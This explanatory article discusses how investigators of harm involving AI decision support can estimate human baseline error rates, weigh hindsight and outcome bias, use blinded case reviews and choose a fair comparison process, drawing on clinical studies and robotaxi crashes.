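# Human baseline error rates in the investigation of incidents involving AI decision support

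## The question an investigator faces

AI decision support is software that recommends, ranks or flags while a person makes the final decision. Doctors use it to read scans and list possible diagnoses, and pilots and military staff use similar systems. When a person acts on such a recommendation and someone is harmed, an investigator has to determine whether the software made the difference. The answer depends on how often people make the same error without the software. Organisations seldom measure this figure, which is called the human baseline or unaided error rate. The same problem arises with a missed tumour, a cockpit warning or a military strike such as the one on Minab, in Iran.

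In an invented case, a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain and slight breathlessness. The hospital's software rates his risk of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, as low. The doctor reads the rating, agrees with it and sends him home. Two days later the man collapses from a clot and survives with permanent damage to his heart. The hospital's log shows the wrong rating, the doctor opening it, and the discharge eleven minutes later.

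The log records the order of events, which is not enough to show that the AI caused the injury. The doctor may have been about to order a scan until the rating put her off, or she may have already made up her mind at the bedside and would have discharged the patient anyway. Doctors also miss clots when they aren't using software. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) lists pulmonary embolism among the conditions most prone to a late or missed diagnosis. Nobody can rerun the afternoon with the software switched off, but an investigator can sometimes find out how often comparable doctors, seeing comparable patients, miss the clot unaided.

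### Three error rates

Three different rates can bear on the case:

- The unaided error rate is how often people doing the same task on the same kind of case err without the AI.
- The assisted error rate is how often people err when they have the AI's output in front of them.
- The AI-alone error rate is how often the AI's own output is wrong, whatever the person then does with it.

The error rate cited after an incident is usually that of the AI alone, probably because it is the easiest to measure. That rate alone doesn't show whether the software reduced errors. Suppose the software misses 10% of clots. Relying on it would be an improvement if doctors on their own miss 20%, but a hazard if they miss 5%. Even this comparison is incomplete, because doctors don't always follow the software. They catch some of its errors, adopt others, and sometimes overrule it when it is right.

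The share of AI errors that people adopt varies widely. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, some unaided and some with output from GPT-4, now an old language model. The model's top answer was right in 65% to 80% of cases, depending on the format of the output. When it was wrong, the radiologists gave the same wrong answer between 25% and 80% of the time. The highest rates came when the model gave a ranked list of five diagnoses. When it gave a single diagnosis or a step-by-step explanation, the rates were about 31% or below. At the two extremes, 100 wrong ratings in the invented hospital would lead to 25 or 80 missed clots, with the same AI-alone rate.

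A very good AI-alone rate is no better as a guide to how people perform with the AI's help. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with conventional resources had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 74%. Those who also had a language model scored 76%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. These are rubric scores, not error rates, but a prediction of the assisted score based on the model's own score would have been much too high.

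The choice of comparison matters too. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark for medical AI, found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, against 37% for a hypothetical policy of doing nothing. Even the worst model did better than inaction, but in an emergency department the alternative to the software is a doctor, so the relevant comparison is a doctor's error rate.

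### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

In the invented case, the best reason to suspect the software is that the doctor's error matched the software's. This match may reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow or rely on a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it or is missing. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a US statute that exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, its maker does not intend clinicians to rely primarily on its recommendations, though clinicians may still do so in practice.

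*Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The product was fake, and the experimenters had first shown ten correct suggestions to build trust in it, so the drop may not be the same size in a working hospital.

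When a person makes the same error as the software, the match is weaker evidence of the software's influence than it looks. Cusacovich and his co-authors ran 260 simulated consultations with 13 family doctors. The diagnostic software ran in every consultation, but only some of the doctors' screens displayed its suggestions. When a wrong suggestion was displayed, the doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, the doctor still gave it in 19 of 47, presumably because the same features of the case led both them and the software to the same mistake. At that rate, about 21 matches would be expected in the 51 consultations even if the software had no influence.

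The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a large one. The cases were also unusually hard, and one author works for the software's maker. The design still suits this question because it counts coincidences as well as matches. The 25% to 80% that Spitzer and colleagues report covers only matches, so some of those radiologists might have reached the wrong answer anyway.

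A tool can also cause errors while improving decisions overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 after incorrect feedback. At those rates, a tool that was right nine times in ten would raise accuracy by more than 11 points, but an investigator would still find people who had changed a correct answer because of its feedback.

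Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, call a bad decision that the person would not have made without the AI a counterfactual miss. Their worked example uses illustrative numbers. Scaled up to 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have cancer, it comes out like this:

| Patients with cancer | Clinician with AI finds it | Clinician with AI misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician alone would find it | 135 | 10 |
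| Clinician alone would miss it | 25 | 30 |

Clinicians miss 40 cancers with the software and would miss 55 without it, so patients are better off with it. Of the 40 misses that might reach an investigator, 10 happened because of the software and 30 would have happened anyway, but the two kinds of case can look identical in the files. Estimating the probability that the software caused a particular miss requires further assumptions. Hardly anyone investigates the 25 cases in which the cancer was found only because of the software. Lehner and Yeo suppose that reviews would document 80% of the misses caused by the software and 1% of the cancers found only because of it. The hospital's records would then contain about eight of those misses and, more likely than not, none of those finds.

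### What goes into a rate

To compute any of these rates, somebody has to decide what counts as an error. Ground truth is the correct answer, or the best available substitute, used to score a decision. For the man with the clot, a later scan supplies it. It is much harder to settle whether the discharge was unsafe given what the doctor knew at the time. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compared an automated judge with a reference standard set by clinicians, both rating clinical decisions made by AI. The judge rated 50.0% of the decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinicians' standard. Potential harm was also where the clinicians agreed least among themselves. A hospital that scored its assisted decisions by one method and its unaided decisions by the other could find a twofold difference in error rates where none existed.

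An error rate also needs a denominator, which is the number of decisions, including those that went well, out of which the errors arose. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that hospitals count adverse events without calculating rates, and that several denominators are available. One could divide by every output of the software (a single hospital stay can produce hundreds), every decision in which a clinician responded to an output, or every patient encounter in which the software was running. Each choice gives a different rate for the same harms. Public collections of incidents do not help much. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit register, relies on journalism, and Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that it over-represents cases that attract attention.

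Santoro adds that even a clean rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision "cannot by itself tell us whether AI caused those outcomes". Establishing that requires a comparison with unassisted care, which is possible in ordinary practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared visits with and without a tool called AI Consult in working clinics and found roughly one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits with the tool.

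### Cause, fault and prevention

Incident reports tend to treat three questions as one: whether the AI caused the harm, whether anyone was at fault, and what would prevent a recurrence. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains how providers of high-risk AI should report serious incidents, lists early warning, accountability and corrective action as aims of that reporting duty. One report may well serve all three aims, but each requires different evidence.

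On causation, the usual test is whether the AI was a but-for cause, meaning a factor without which the harm would not have happened. A contributing factor is a condition that made the harm more likely or worse, whether or not it was a but-for cause. The Commission's draft adopts a but-for test, and relaxes it to include harm that would probably not have occurred. Its examples are less careful. In one, an AI misreads a scan, "leading a physician to make an incorrect diagnosis", which takes for granted the very thing an investigator has to establish. Another has an AI rate a patient as low risk, so that a doctor overlooks a condition "which otherwise would have been easily identified". That clause is the human baseline, put in by assumption. (The guidance is not yet in use. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank,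 lists it as a draft and gives December 2027 and August 2028 as starting dates for the reporting duty, depending on the type of system.)

Sometimes an investigator can establish causation without a measured baseline. If the doctor had typed "probable embolism, order scan" and deleted it after seeing the rating, the record would come close to establishing causation. Lehner and Yeo give an example from driving. In October 2023 a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. A human driver, they argue, would not have done that. Their argument is compatible with a study published about a week earlier, which reported 94% fewer at-fault accidents for the same robotaxis than for human-driven taxis.

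If the record shows only that the doctor saw the rating and agreed, an investigator will find it hard to avoid using the baseline. Hoffmann counts an event as AI harm only if the AI's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. The log in the invented case would arguably show such a link, but not whether the man would have gone home anyway. Calling the software a "contributing factor" sets a lower standard but still requires the comparison, because the software must have made the harm more likely than it would have been otherwise. But it may be enough to know the direction of the effect, and experiments such as Dratsch's offer some evidence of that.

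Fault is judged against a standard of care, meaning what a competent clinician, hospital or developer should have done. The unaided error rate is only indirectly relevant, because a common error can be negligent and a rare one blameless. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision, though some argue that doctors may one day be negligent for failing to use a good tool. The AI-alone error rate is more useful for judging fault than for establishing causation. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on mock trials of radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if it had agreed with the radiologist, but fewer ruled against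 the radiologist when they had data on the AI's error rate. That seems reasonable, because frequent false alarms are a good reason to disagree with a tool, even though they don't show how often unaided radiologists miss a bleed. Others besides doctors may also be at fault. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association now assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations.

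Organisations can often take preventive measures without settling either question. The invented hospital could require doctors to record their own estimate before they see the rating, without knowing whether this would have saved the man. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) describes how ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to AI errors on a similar basis. In the AI Consult study, clinicians at first left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, whether or not they could see the alerts. After the clinics improved the tool and actively promoted its use, the figure fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest. However, a decision to withdraw the tool, the most drastic remedy, does require the baseline, because switching it off will injure more patients if doctors miss more clots without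 it.

### Two ways of getting it wrong

An investigator who has no baseline will be inclined to blame the software because it is newer than the other possible causes, such as vague symptoms and a crowded department. Hindsight makes this worse. Lehner and Yeo expect experts who review an AI error to believe, confidently and often wrongly, that they would not have made it themselves. The clinician may also be blamed. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a 2026 survey in Romania, found that 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis and 49.5% held the developer responsible, with respondents able to name more than one party. A doctor who would have made the same error without the software may be accused of deferring to it.

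Refusing to make any finding until someone produces the human error rate is just as bad. A hospital that didn't measure how often its doctors missed clots before it installed the software will find that harder to measure afterwards, and the vendor has little reason to pay for a study that might go against it. Meanwhile, the vendor can answer every incident by pointing out that doctors miss clots too, which would be true even if the tool doubled the number they miss.

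## Establishing what the AI did in the case

An investigator can do a lot before a human error rate is available, and some of it has to start within hours because vendors update their software, hospitals overwrite logs, and the layout of the screen the doctor saw may change within days. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) advises companies to include evidence preservation in their incident plans. The AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) normally gives the provider of a high-risk system at most 15 days to report a serious incident. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

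In the invented case of the man sent home with a clot, the investigator would want copies of:

- The exact model version and its settings, such as the score at which "low" becomes "high". For a language model, this includes its standing instructions and any documents it retrieved.
- The inputs as the software received them, which may differ from what the patient's record contains now.
- The full output, including any scores or warnings that the screen left out.
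- The screen as the doctor saw it, including whether she had to scroll or click to reach the rating.
- The timestamps from every machine involved, with a check on whether their clocks agree. A clock that is six minutes out can reverse the order in which the doctor read the rating and typed her diagnosis.

The list should also include the provider's technical documentation. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a system that falls short of the performance stated in that documentation has malfunctioned. The guidance also gives misclassifications as an example of an incident or malfunction, so a single wrong rating may qualify. But without the documentation, nobody can tell an expected miss from a sign that the software has got worse.

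### From source data to harm

The investigator next draws the chain of events. Hoffmann uses the term "chain of harm" for the events between an AI system's deployment and the harm. An investigation needs to start earlier than deployment, because an output can be wrong due to data that somebody entered long before (stale data is an issue in the Minab strike). In the invented case, a nurse types the man's pulse and history into his record, and the record system passes some of those fields to the software. The software produces a rating, the doctor opens it, and she discharges him without a scan. At each link the investigator notes where the information came from, when it arrived and whether anyone could have checked it.

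Establishing whether the AI's output influenced the doctor takes the most care. An access log can show that a window was open, but not that she read it. Timing can rule out influence, since a rating that appeared after the discharge order cannot have prompted it. Timing can also show that a person had no real chance to intervene. Hoffmann cites US traffic-safety investigators who found many crashes in which a car's driver-assistance system handed control back less than one second before impact.

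The investigator also needs to know what the doctor believed before she saw the rating. Draft orders, deleted text, messages to colleagues and the first diagnosis in the notes can help. Occasionally the person admits that the AI influenced them. Hoffmann describes a US judge who did so after an appeal had reduced a sentence. He said he had been influenced towards a harsher sentence by a risk score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending.

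An admission like that is useful, but even honest people misremember what they used to believe. In a study reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A doctor who now knows about the clot may sincerely remember having worried about one. Investigators should interview her early and give more weight to records made at the time than to her recollection.

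Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose a way to put a number on the person's share in forming a judgement. It uses three probability estimates: one from the person's own observations alone (H), one from the system's information alone (S), and one from both together (B). The score is

D(B,S) / [D(B,S) + D(B,H)]

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A score of 1 means that the system's information had no influence on the combined estimate, and 0 means that the person's own had none. Suppose the doctor's examination alone implied a 20% chance of a clot, the software's rating alone implied 2%, and the two together implied 5%. The score is then about 0.26, so the rating shaped the estimate much more than the examination did.

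That still doesn't show whether the rating was a but-for cause. If the doctor orders a scan whenever the chance of a clot exceeds 10%, the rating stopped her from ordering one. If she orders one above 3%, an estimate of 5% should have led to a scan anyway, so something else explains why she didn't order it. The measure also assumes that people combine information optimally, and an investigator will rarely have even one of the three estimates. The measure is probably more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a calculation.

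### Rerunning the system

Some tests can settle causation, or come close, without any error rate. The simplest is to run the same version of the software on the same input. If the result differs from the logged one, the log is incomplete, the version is wrong, or the software doesn't always give the same answer. Language models often vary, so one rerun is not enough. If 48 of 50 reruns produce a "low" rating, the software makes this error reliably on this patient, but if only 5 do, the doctor was unlucky to get it. The difference matters a lot for prevention, although the doctor saw a "low" rating in either case.

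A rerun should also check whether the AI reached a correct answer for the right reason. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* examined interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a negative result. Two radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms and determined whether the AI had marked the actual lesion. An AI can flag the correct breast because of a harmless spot elsewhere in it and still miss the cancer.

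In the substitution test, the investigator corrects a faulty input and runs the software again. Say the man had a knee operation three weeks earlier, which raises the risk of a clot, and his record omitted it. If adding the operation changes the rating to "high", the missing entry explains the error. If the rating stays "low", the fault is more likely in the software. The investigator should correct one input at a time, or it will be unclear which correction changed the rating.

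In the removal test, the investigator sets aside the AI's output and considers whether the remaining evidence still supported the wrong decision. Sometimes the answer is clear. If a blood test had wrongly ruled out a clot, and the hospital's protocol was to send such patients home, the man would very likely have been sent home even without the software. If the protocol required a scan for anyone with breathlessness and recent surgery, and the doctor normally followed it, the investigator has reason to suspect that the AI's rating led to the wrong decision. In most cases the remaining evidence is mixed, and the investigator has to judge what a doctor would have concluded from it.

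The reruns are impossible if the vendor has retired the model and kept no copy, and running its successor shows only what the successor does. The hospital's log still shows what the doctor saw, and old outputs for similar patients may reveal whether the same version made the same error repeatedly. But it may be impossible to tell whether the fault was in the data or the software, and the finding should then leave that open. If the vendor does have an archived copy, the investigator should supervise the rerun, since the vendor has an interest in the result.

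### Four patterns

These tests help to separate four patterns, which have different implications.

| Pattern | What the records and reruns show |
| --- | --- |
| The AI introduced the error | The inputs were right, the output was wrong, and the person followed it |
| The AI passed on an error in the data | The output was wrong but comes out right once someone corrects the input |
| The AI failed to catch a human error | The person had already decided wrongly, and the AI agreed or gave no warning |
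| The person ignored the AI | The output was right and on the screen, and the person did something else |

When the AI introduced the error, the AI may be a but-for cause of the incident, but the person might have made the same error unaided. That doubt is smallest when the software in effect made the decision. Hoffmann describes an algorithm in Arkansas that set disabled people's home care hours. Many recipients lost hours although their needs had not changed since the previous year. Scrutiny in court revealed mistakes in how the algorithm handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which led it to miscalculate hours for more than 19% of beneficiaries. For people with unchanged needs, the previous year's assessment fairly indicates what would have happened without the algorithm.

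When the AI passed on an error already in the data, the outcome might have been the same without it, because a person working from the same record would have had the same wrong information. The investigator has to find out whether people doing the task by hand would have checked the original source. A doctor taking a history, for example, might well have asked the patient about past operations. If the software replaced that conversation, it contributed to the harm even though it processed its inputs correctly. In either case, the first thing to fix is the data.

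If the AI failed to catch a human error, the decision would have been wrong without any AI, so the AI is not a but-for cause when compared with having no software. It may be one when compared with software that worked as promised. If the doctor was leaning towards discharge and the "low" rating stopped her from taking a second look, the case is closer to one in which the AI introduced the error. Only evidence of what she believed before she saw the rating can distinguish these cases.

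If the person ignored a correct output, the software's answer did not cause the harm, but its track record may explain why the person ignored it. Douer and Meyer cite the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive resigned, but Douer and Meyer question whether ignoring a warning should always lead to resignation, given how many false alarms such systems produce. An investigator should therefore obtain the earlier alerts as well as the correct one.

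Real cases can fit more than one pattern. Hoffmann also describes voice-recognition software used to detect cheating in an English test for UK immigrants. It flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree to invalidate a result, and reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government cancelled visas on that basis. The software introduced the suspicion, and the reviewers confirmed much of it. They should have noticed that a 97% flag rate was absurd.

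### Hindsight and outcome bias

Several of these steps require someone to judge what the evidence looked like at the time. That person usually knows how the case ended, which can distort the judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias leads people to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly.

In Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, Israeli students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students also read a final sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had really happened. In all 24 comparisons, these students rated the reported outcome as more likely than did students who had read only the account, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also affected which facts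 students thought mattered. Those who read that the British had won gave the most weight to the fact that the officers had learned caution after early defeats.

Asking people to disregard the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told a new group to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, the gap was still 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who hadn't known the outcome, the gap was 8.7 points. This last task resembles a reviewer's job of deciding what a reasonable doctor would have seen in the file.

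FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of these experiments and two failures. The successful replication, with 890 participants, found a medium-sized effect. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians. The other failure has a nearly identical summary and may draw on the same data.

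Experiments with doctors are more directly relevant to case review, and they found large effects. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the versions among 112 anaesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, and asked whether the care was appropriate. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Every reviewer knew that something had gone wrong, so the differences reflect only the severity of the injury.

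*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) included case descriptions that left out the outcome. In an abdominal-pain case, 84% of the Dutch doctors who read that version rated the care adequate. The figure was 88% with a good outcome and 44% with a bad one. A good outcome can also make poor care look better. In a chest-pain case, 24% of doctors approved of the care when the patient did well, and 8% when no outcome was given. The outcome made no difference in a headache case that the researchers had chosen as an example of excellent care.

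Outcome bias mostly affects findings of fault, while hindsight bias can distort findings on causation too. To a reviewer who knows about the clot, the breathlessness looks like an obvious sign of it, so the software seems like the only thing that could have dissuaded the doctor from ordering a scan.

Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct the earlier perspective might. In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), people who said they should not consider outcomes when judging decisions considered them anyway. A more promising approach is to withhold the outcome from reviewers, as PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, recommends.

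### Giving the file to fresh practitioners

In a blinded case review, practitioners who know neither the outcome nor the AI's answer read the file and say what they would do. *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care in Alleged Cases* (Graber, Hartz and colleagues, 2005) describes a precedent from a malpractice case that did not involve AI. The researchers summarised the records of a woman who had died in hospital of a perforated ulcer, ending the summary a few hours before her death. They sent it to 20 randomly chosen doctors from communities of similar size. Eighteen replied, for $50 each, and 16 of them rated the care below standard.

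Their results also show that the error rate can depend heavily on how the error is defined. Half of the 18 left an ulcer off their list of possible diagnoses, which is an error rate of 50%. But all 18 would have ordered a scan or called a surgeon on admission, so the error rate for their actions was zero. The investigator should define the error before sending out the file, and should normally choose the action that led to the harm, which in the invented case is discharging the man without a scan.

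Suppose 20 emergency doctors review a patient's file without the software, and 7 of them (35%) would have sent him home. Competent doctors can evidently make this error unaided, but the file contained enough information for the other 13 to avoid it. With only 20 reviewers, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for doctors like these runs from about 18% to 57%.

The result doesn't show what this doctor would have done. She may be more careful than her peers, or she may have been at the end of a long shift, and she saw the man while the reviewers saw only a file. Concluding that there is a 65% probability that the software caused the error would also require further assumptions. More lopsided results are easier to use. If none of the 20 made the error, the true rate is probably below about 14%, and something other than the evidence in the file probably misled her. If 19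 made it, the rating probably made little difference.

A second group of 20 could review the same file with the rating included. If 14 of them sent the man home, compared with 7 in the first group, that would suggest the rating sways doctors in this case. With groups this small, even this doubling falls just short of conventional statistical significance, so a larger panel is worth paying for if enough reviewers are available.

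The file can bias the test. If the doctor wrote her notes after reading the rating, she may have described the breathlessness as mild because the software had already reassured her, or left out questions she would otherwise have asked. The software then influences the reviewers even though they don't see its rating, and more of them will make the error. The best protection is to include only material recorded before she opened the rating, though this may leave little in the file. Graber and his co-authors add that the method is hard to use when the facts are in dispute, such as whether a doctor recommended a test.

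Reviewers may also guess the reason for the review. Graber's doctors knew that the case was real and that the survey was meant to improve the malpractice system, so they could easily have suspected a bad outcome. People who expect a problem look harder for one. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same images in a test session where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Both settings included marks from older detection software, so neither figure is an unaided error rate, but the gap suggests that a panel that expects a problem will miss less than doctors on an ordinary shift.

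A test session doesn't always make people perform better. In *The "laboratory" effect (2008)*, nine radiologists did significantly better in the clinic than when they later read the same mammograms in a laboratory. Evans and her co-authors also saw somewhat more false alarms in their test session, although that difference could be due to chance. Alert reviewers may be more willing to raise an alarm. That would make 7 out of 20 an underestimate if the error was a missed clot, but it could make the count too high if the error was an unnecessary operation.

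Mixing the file with others, including cases that ended well, makes it harder for reviewers to guess which one is under investigation. It also shows how often they see problems where there were none. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024), five radiologists reviewed a mixed set of earlier screening images. At least two of the five marked something suspicious in 42.9% of the images from women whose cancer appeared at the next screening round, and in 47.8% of those from women whose next screening was negative. An investigator who showed them only the first group might have concluded that the original readers had missed a lot. The reviewers also differed widely. Of the 91 images from women with a later cancer, one reviewer marked 16 as suspicious and another marked 45, so the findings of a panel of one or two experts could depend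 heavily on who is chosen.

The most convincing way to disguise the case is to insert it into people's normal work, as Evans and her co-authors did. None of their radiologists reported recognising an inserted case, but the radiologists had agreed in advance to take part, and the researchers had to invent patient identities and keep the readings out of official records. This is feasible for scans because radiologists often read them without meeting the patient, but it is much harder for a man with chest pain because an emergency doctor would expect to see him in person.

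## Choosing what to compare the AI-assisted decision with

The comparison process is the specified way people would have made the decision without the AI. The investigator has to specify one before looking at error rates, because different choices can give opposite answers. In the invented hospital, it could be a panel of fresh practitioners reading the file without the software's rating. It could also be the same doctor on the same busy shift with the software switched off, or the department as it ran before the hospital bought the software, perhaps with more doctors and more time for each patient.

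Deleting the AI from the story doesn't avoid the choice, because a doctor with no rating would still have had to do something about the man's chest pain. Teng (2026), in *Loss Counterfactuals*, makes the same objection to the legal scholar Glanville Williams's proposal that courts remove the alleged cause and imagine nothing in its place. Teng argues that something always takes its place, since a person who doesn't catch the train to London must do something else. According to Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, the law already replaces the cause with something specific, which in a liability case is the defendant acting lawfully.

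### One crash, two comparisons

A robotaxi crash shows how much can depend on the choice of comparison. Robotaxis drive themselves, so they aren't decision support, but people have argued about human comparisons for them in unusual detail. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, as she ran out between stopped cars. She had minor injuries. Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also reported that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

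Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that this comparison starts too late, since it tests how fast the car reacted once the girl was visible. He argues that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down earlier because it was drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars around. He also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. The speed limit doesn't establish whether a careful driver would have slowed down. According to the preliminary facts in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one.

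Waymo and Koopman could both be right, because a car can brake better than a person and still approach a school too fast. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a newer model for collision avoidance that it calls a "careful, competent human driver benchmark", which is almost Koopman's phrase. UN News (2026) reports that new international rules require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. Neither phrase specifies whether the comparison begins when the child appears or when the car turns into the street, so an investigator should record the starting point as well as the standard.

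### Four comparison processes

For AI decision support, four comparisons come up most often.

| Comparison process | Question it answers | Who tends to favour it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same people at the same pace, with the tool switched off | Did the software's output make this decision worse? | Vendors, since rushed people are easier to beat |
| The process the tool replaced, with its staff and time | Did adopting the tool make decisions worse? | Injured people, and staff who opposed the change |
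| The best available process without AI | Should the organisation have used something else? | Critics of the tool and sellers of alternatives |
| A competent practitioner, as the law would define one | Did someone fall below the required standard, and did that matter? | Either side, depending on how demanding the standard is |

Suppose that doctors using the hospital's software miss 8% of clots. The same doctors, equally rushed, miss 12% without it. Before the hospital bought the software, they had twice as long with each patient and missed 6%. A nearby hospital misses 5% using a written checklist and a blood test. The software then cuts misses by a third, but the miss rate is still a third higher than under the old process and 60% higher than at the other hospital. The legal standard concerns whether a competent doctor would have ordered a scan for this man, so it doesn't supply a fourth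 rate.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, build this dependence into a formula. They measure how blameworthy a process a is for an error by comparing it with a reference process a′:

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(error under a) − P(error under a′)}

In the example, the result is 0 percentage points when the reference is the same doctors with the software off, 2 when it is the old process and 3 when it is the checklist. The formula does not determine which reference is right, and neither does any later calculation, including the excess fraction, which subtracts the unaided error rate from the assisted one.

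The comparison should depend on the suspected cause. If the investigator suspects the "low" rating, the natural comparison is the same shift without a rating. If the investigator suspects the decision to buy the software, it is the department as it would have run if the hospital had not bought it, which may be the old process. The best available process is useful for deciding what to change, but it is a poor guide to what caused the incident unless the hospital would have adopted it. If a vendor shipped a defective version, the right comparison may be a working version.

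Teng argues that the law's general rule is to ask what would actually have happened, and that exceptions need a justification. Past practice can be good evidence of what would have happened. In *Robbins*, an English case about a council's poplar trees, the council had previously pruned the trees more heavily than its duty required, so the court could infer that it would have done so again. By the same reasoning, if the doctor used to order scans more readily than the guidelines demanded, her own record is better evidence than the guidelines. Assuming something else tends to help one side. For example, a rule that assumes the defendant would have done only the minimum favours wrongdoers.

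Hindsight can distort the competent-practitioner standard. *Better Than Whom?* (Changing Lanes, 2026), an essay on the Santa Monica crash, points out that if people define reasonable caution only after a crash, they can always say that the car should have been more careful. The essay still concludes that the criticism of Waymo is fair, because any experienced driver would have recognised the warning signs beforehand. That seems right, but what a competent clinician would have recognised is much less clear when a patient in an emergency department has vague symptoms, so the standard there should come from guidelines or a blinded review.

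### What has to match

Having chosen a process, the investigator needs an error rate for it that is comparable with the assisted rate. Several things have to match:

- The mix of cases and their difficulty. Suppose unaided doctors miss 2% of clots in patients with typical symptoms and 12% in the rest, with equal numbers of clots in each group, so that they miss 7% overall. If the hospital uses the software only for the harder group and assisted doctors miss 9%, the software looks harmful although it has cut misses in that group by a quarter.
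- The information available, such as earlier scans or a conversation with the patient.
- The time for each decision.
- The skill of the people, including their experience with this kind of case.
- The definition of an error, including how severe it must be to count.
- The balance of false alarms against misses.

Robotaxi research shows how much work it takes to make a fair comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study by Kusano and colleagues that compared 7.1 million driverless Waymo miles with human benchmarks. Waymo's rate was 55% lower for police-reported crashes and 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury, so the result depended on which crashes were counted. Kusano and colleagues also had to correct for road type and for crashes that people never report. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing by miles is not enough, because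 the geography and operating conditions have to match too. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, list among the difficulties the particular kinds of driving that a robotaxi service does.

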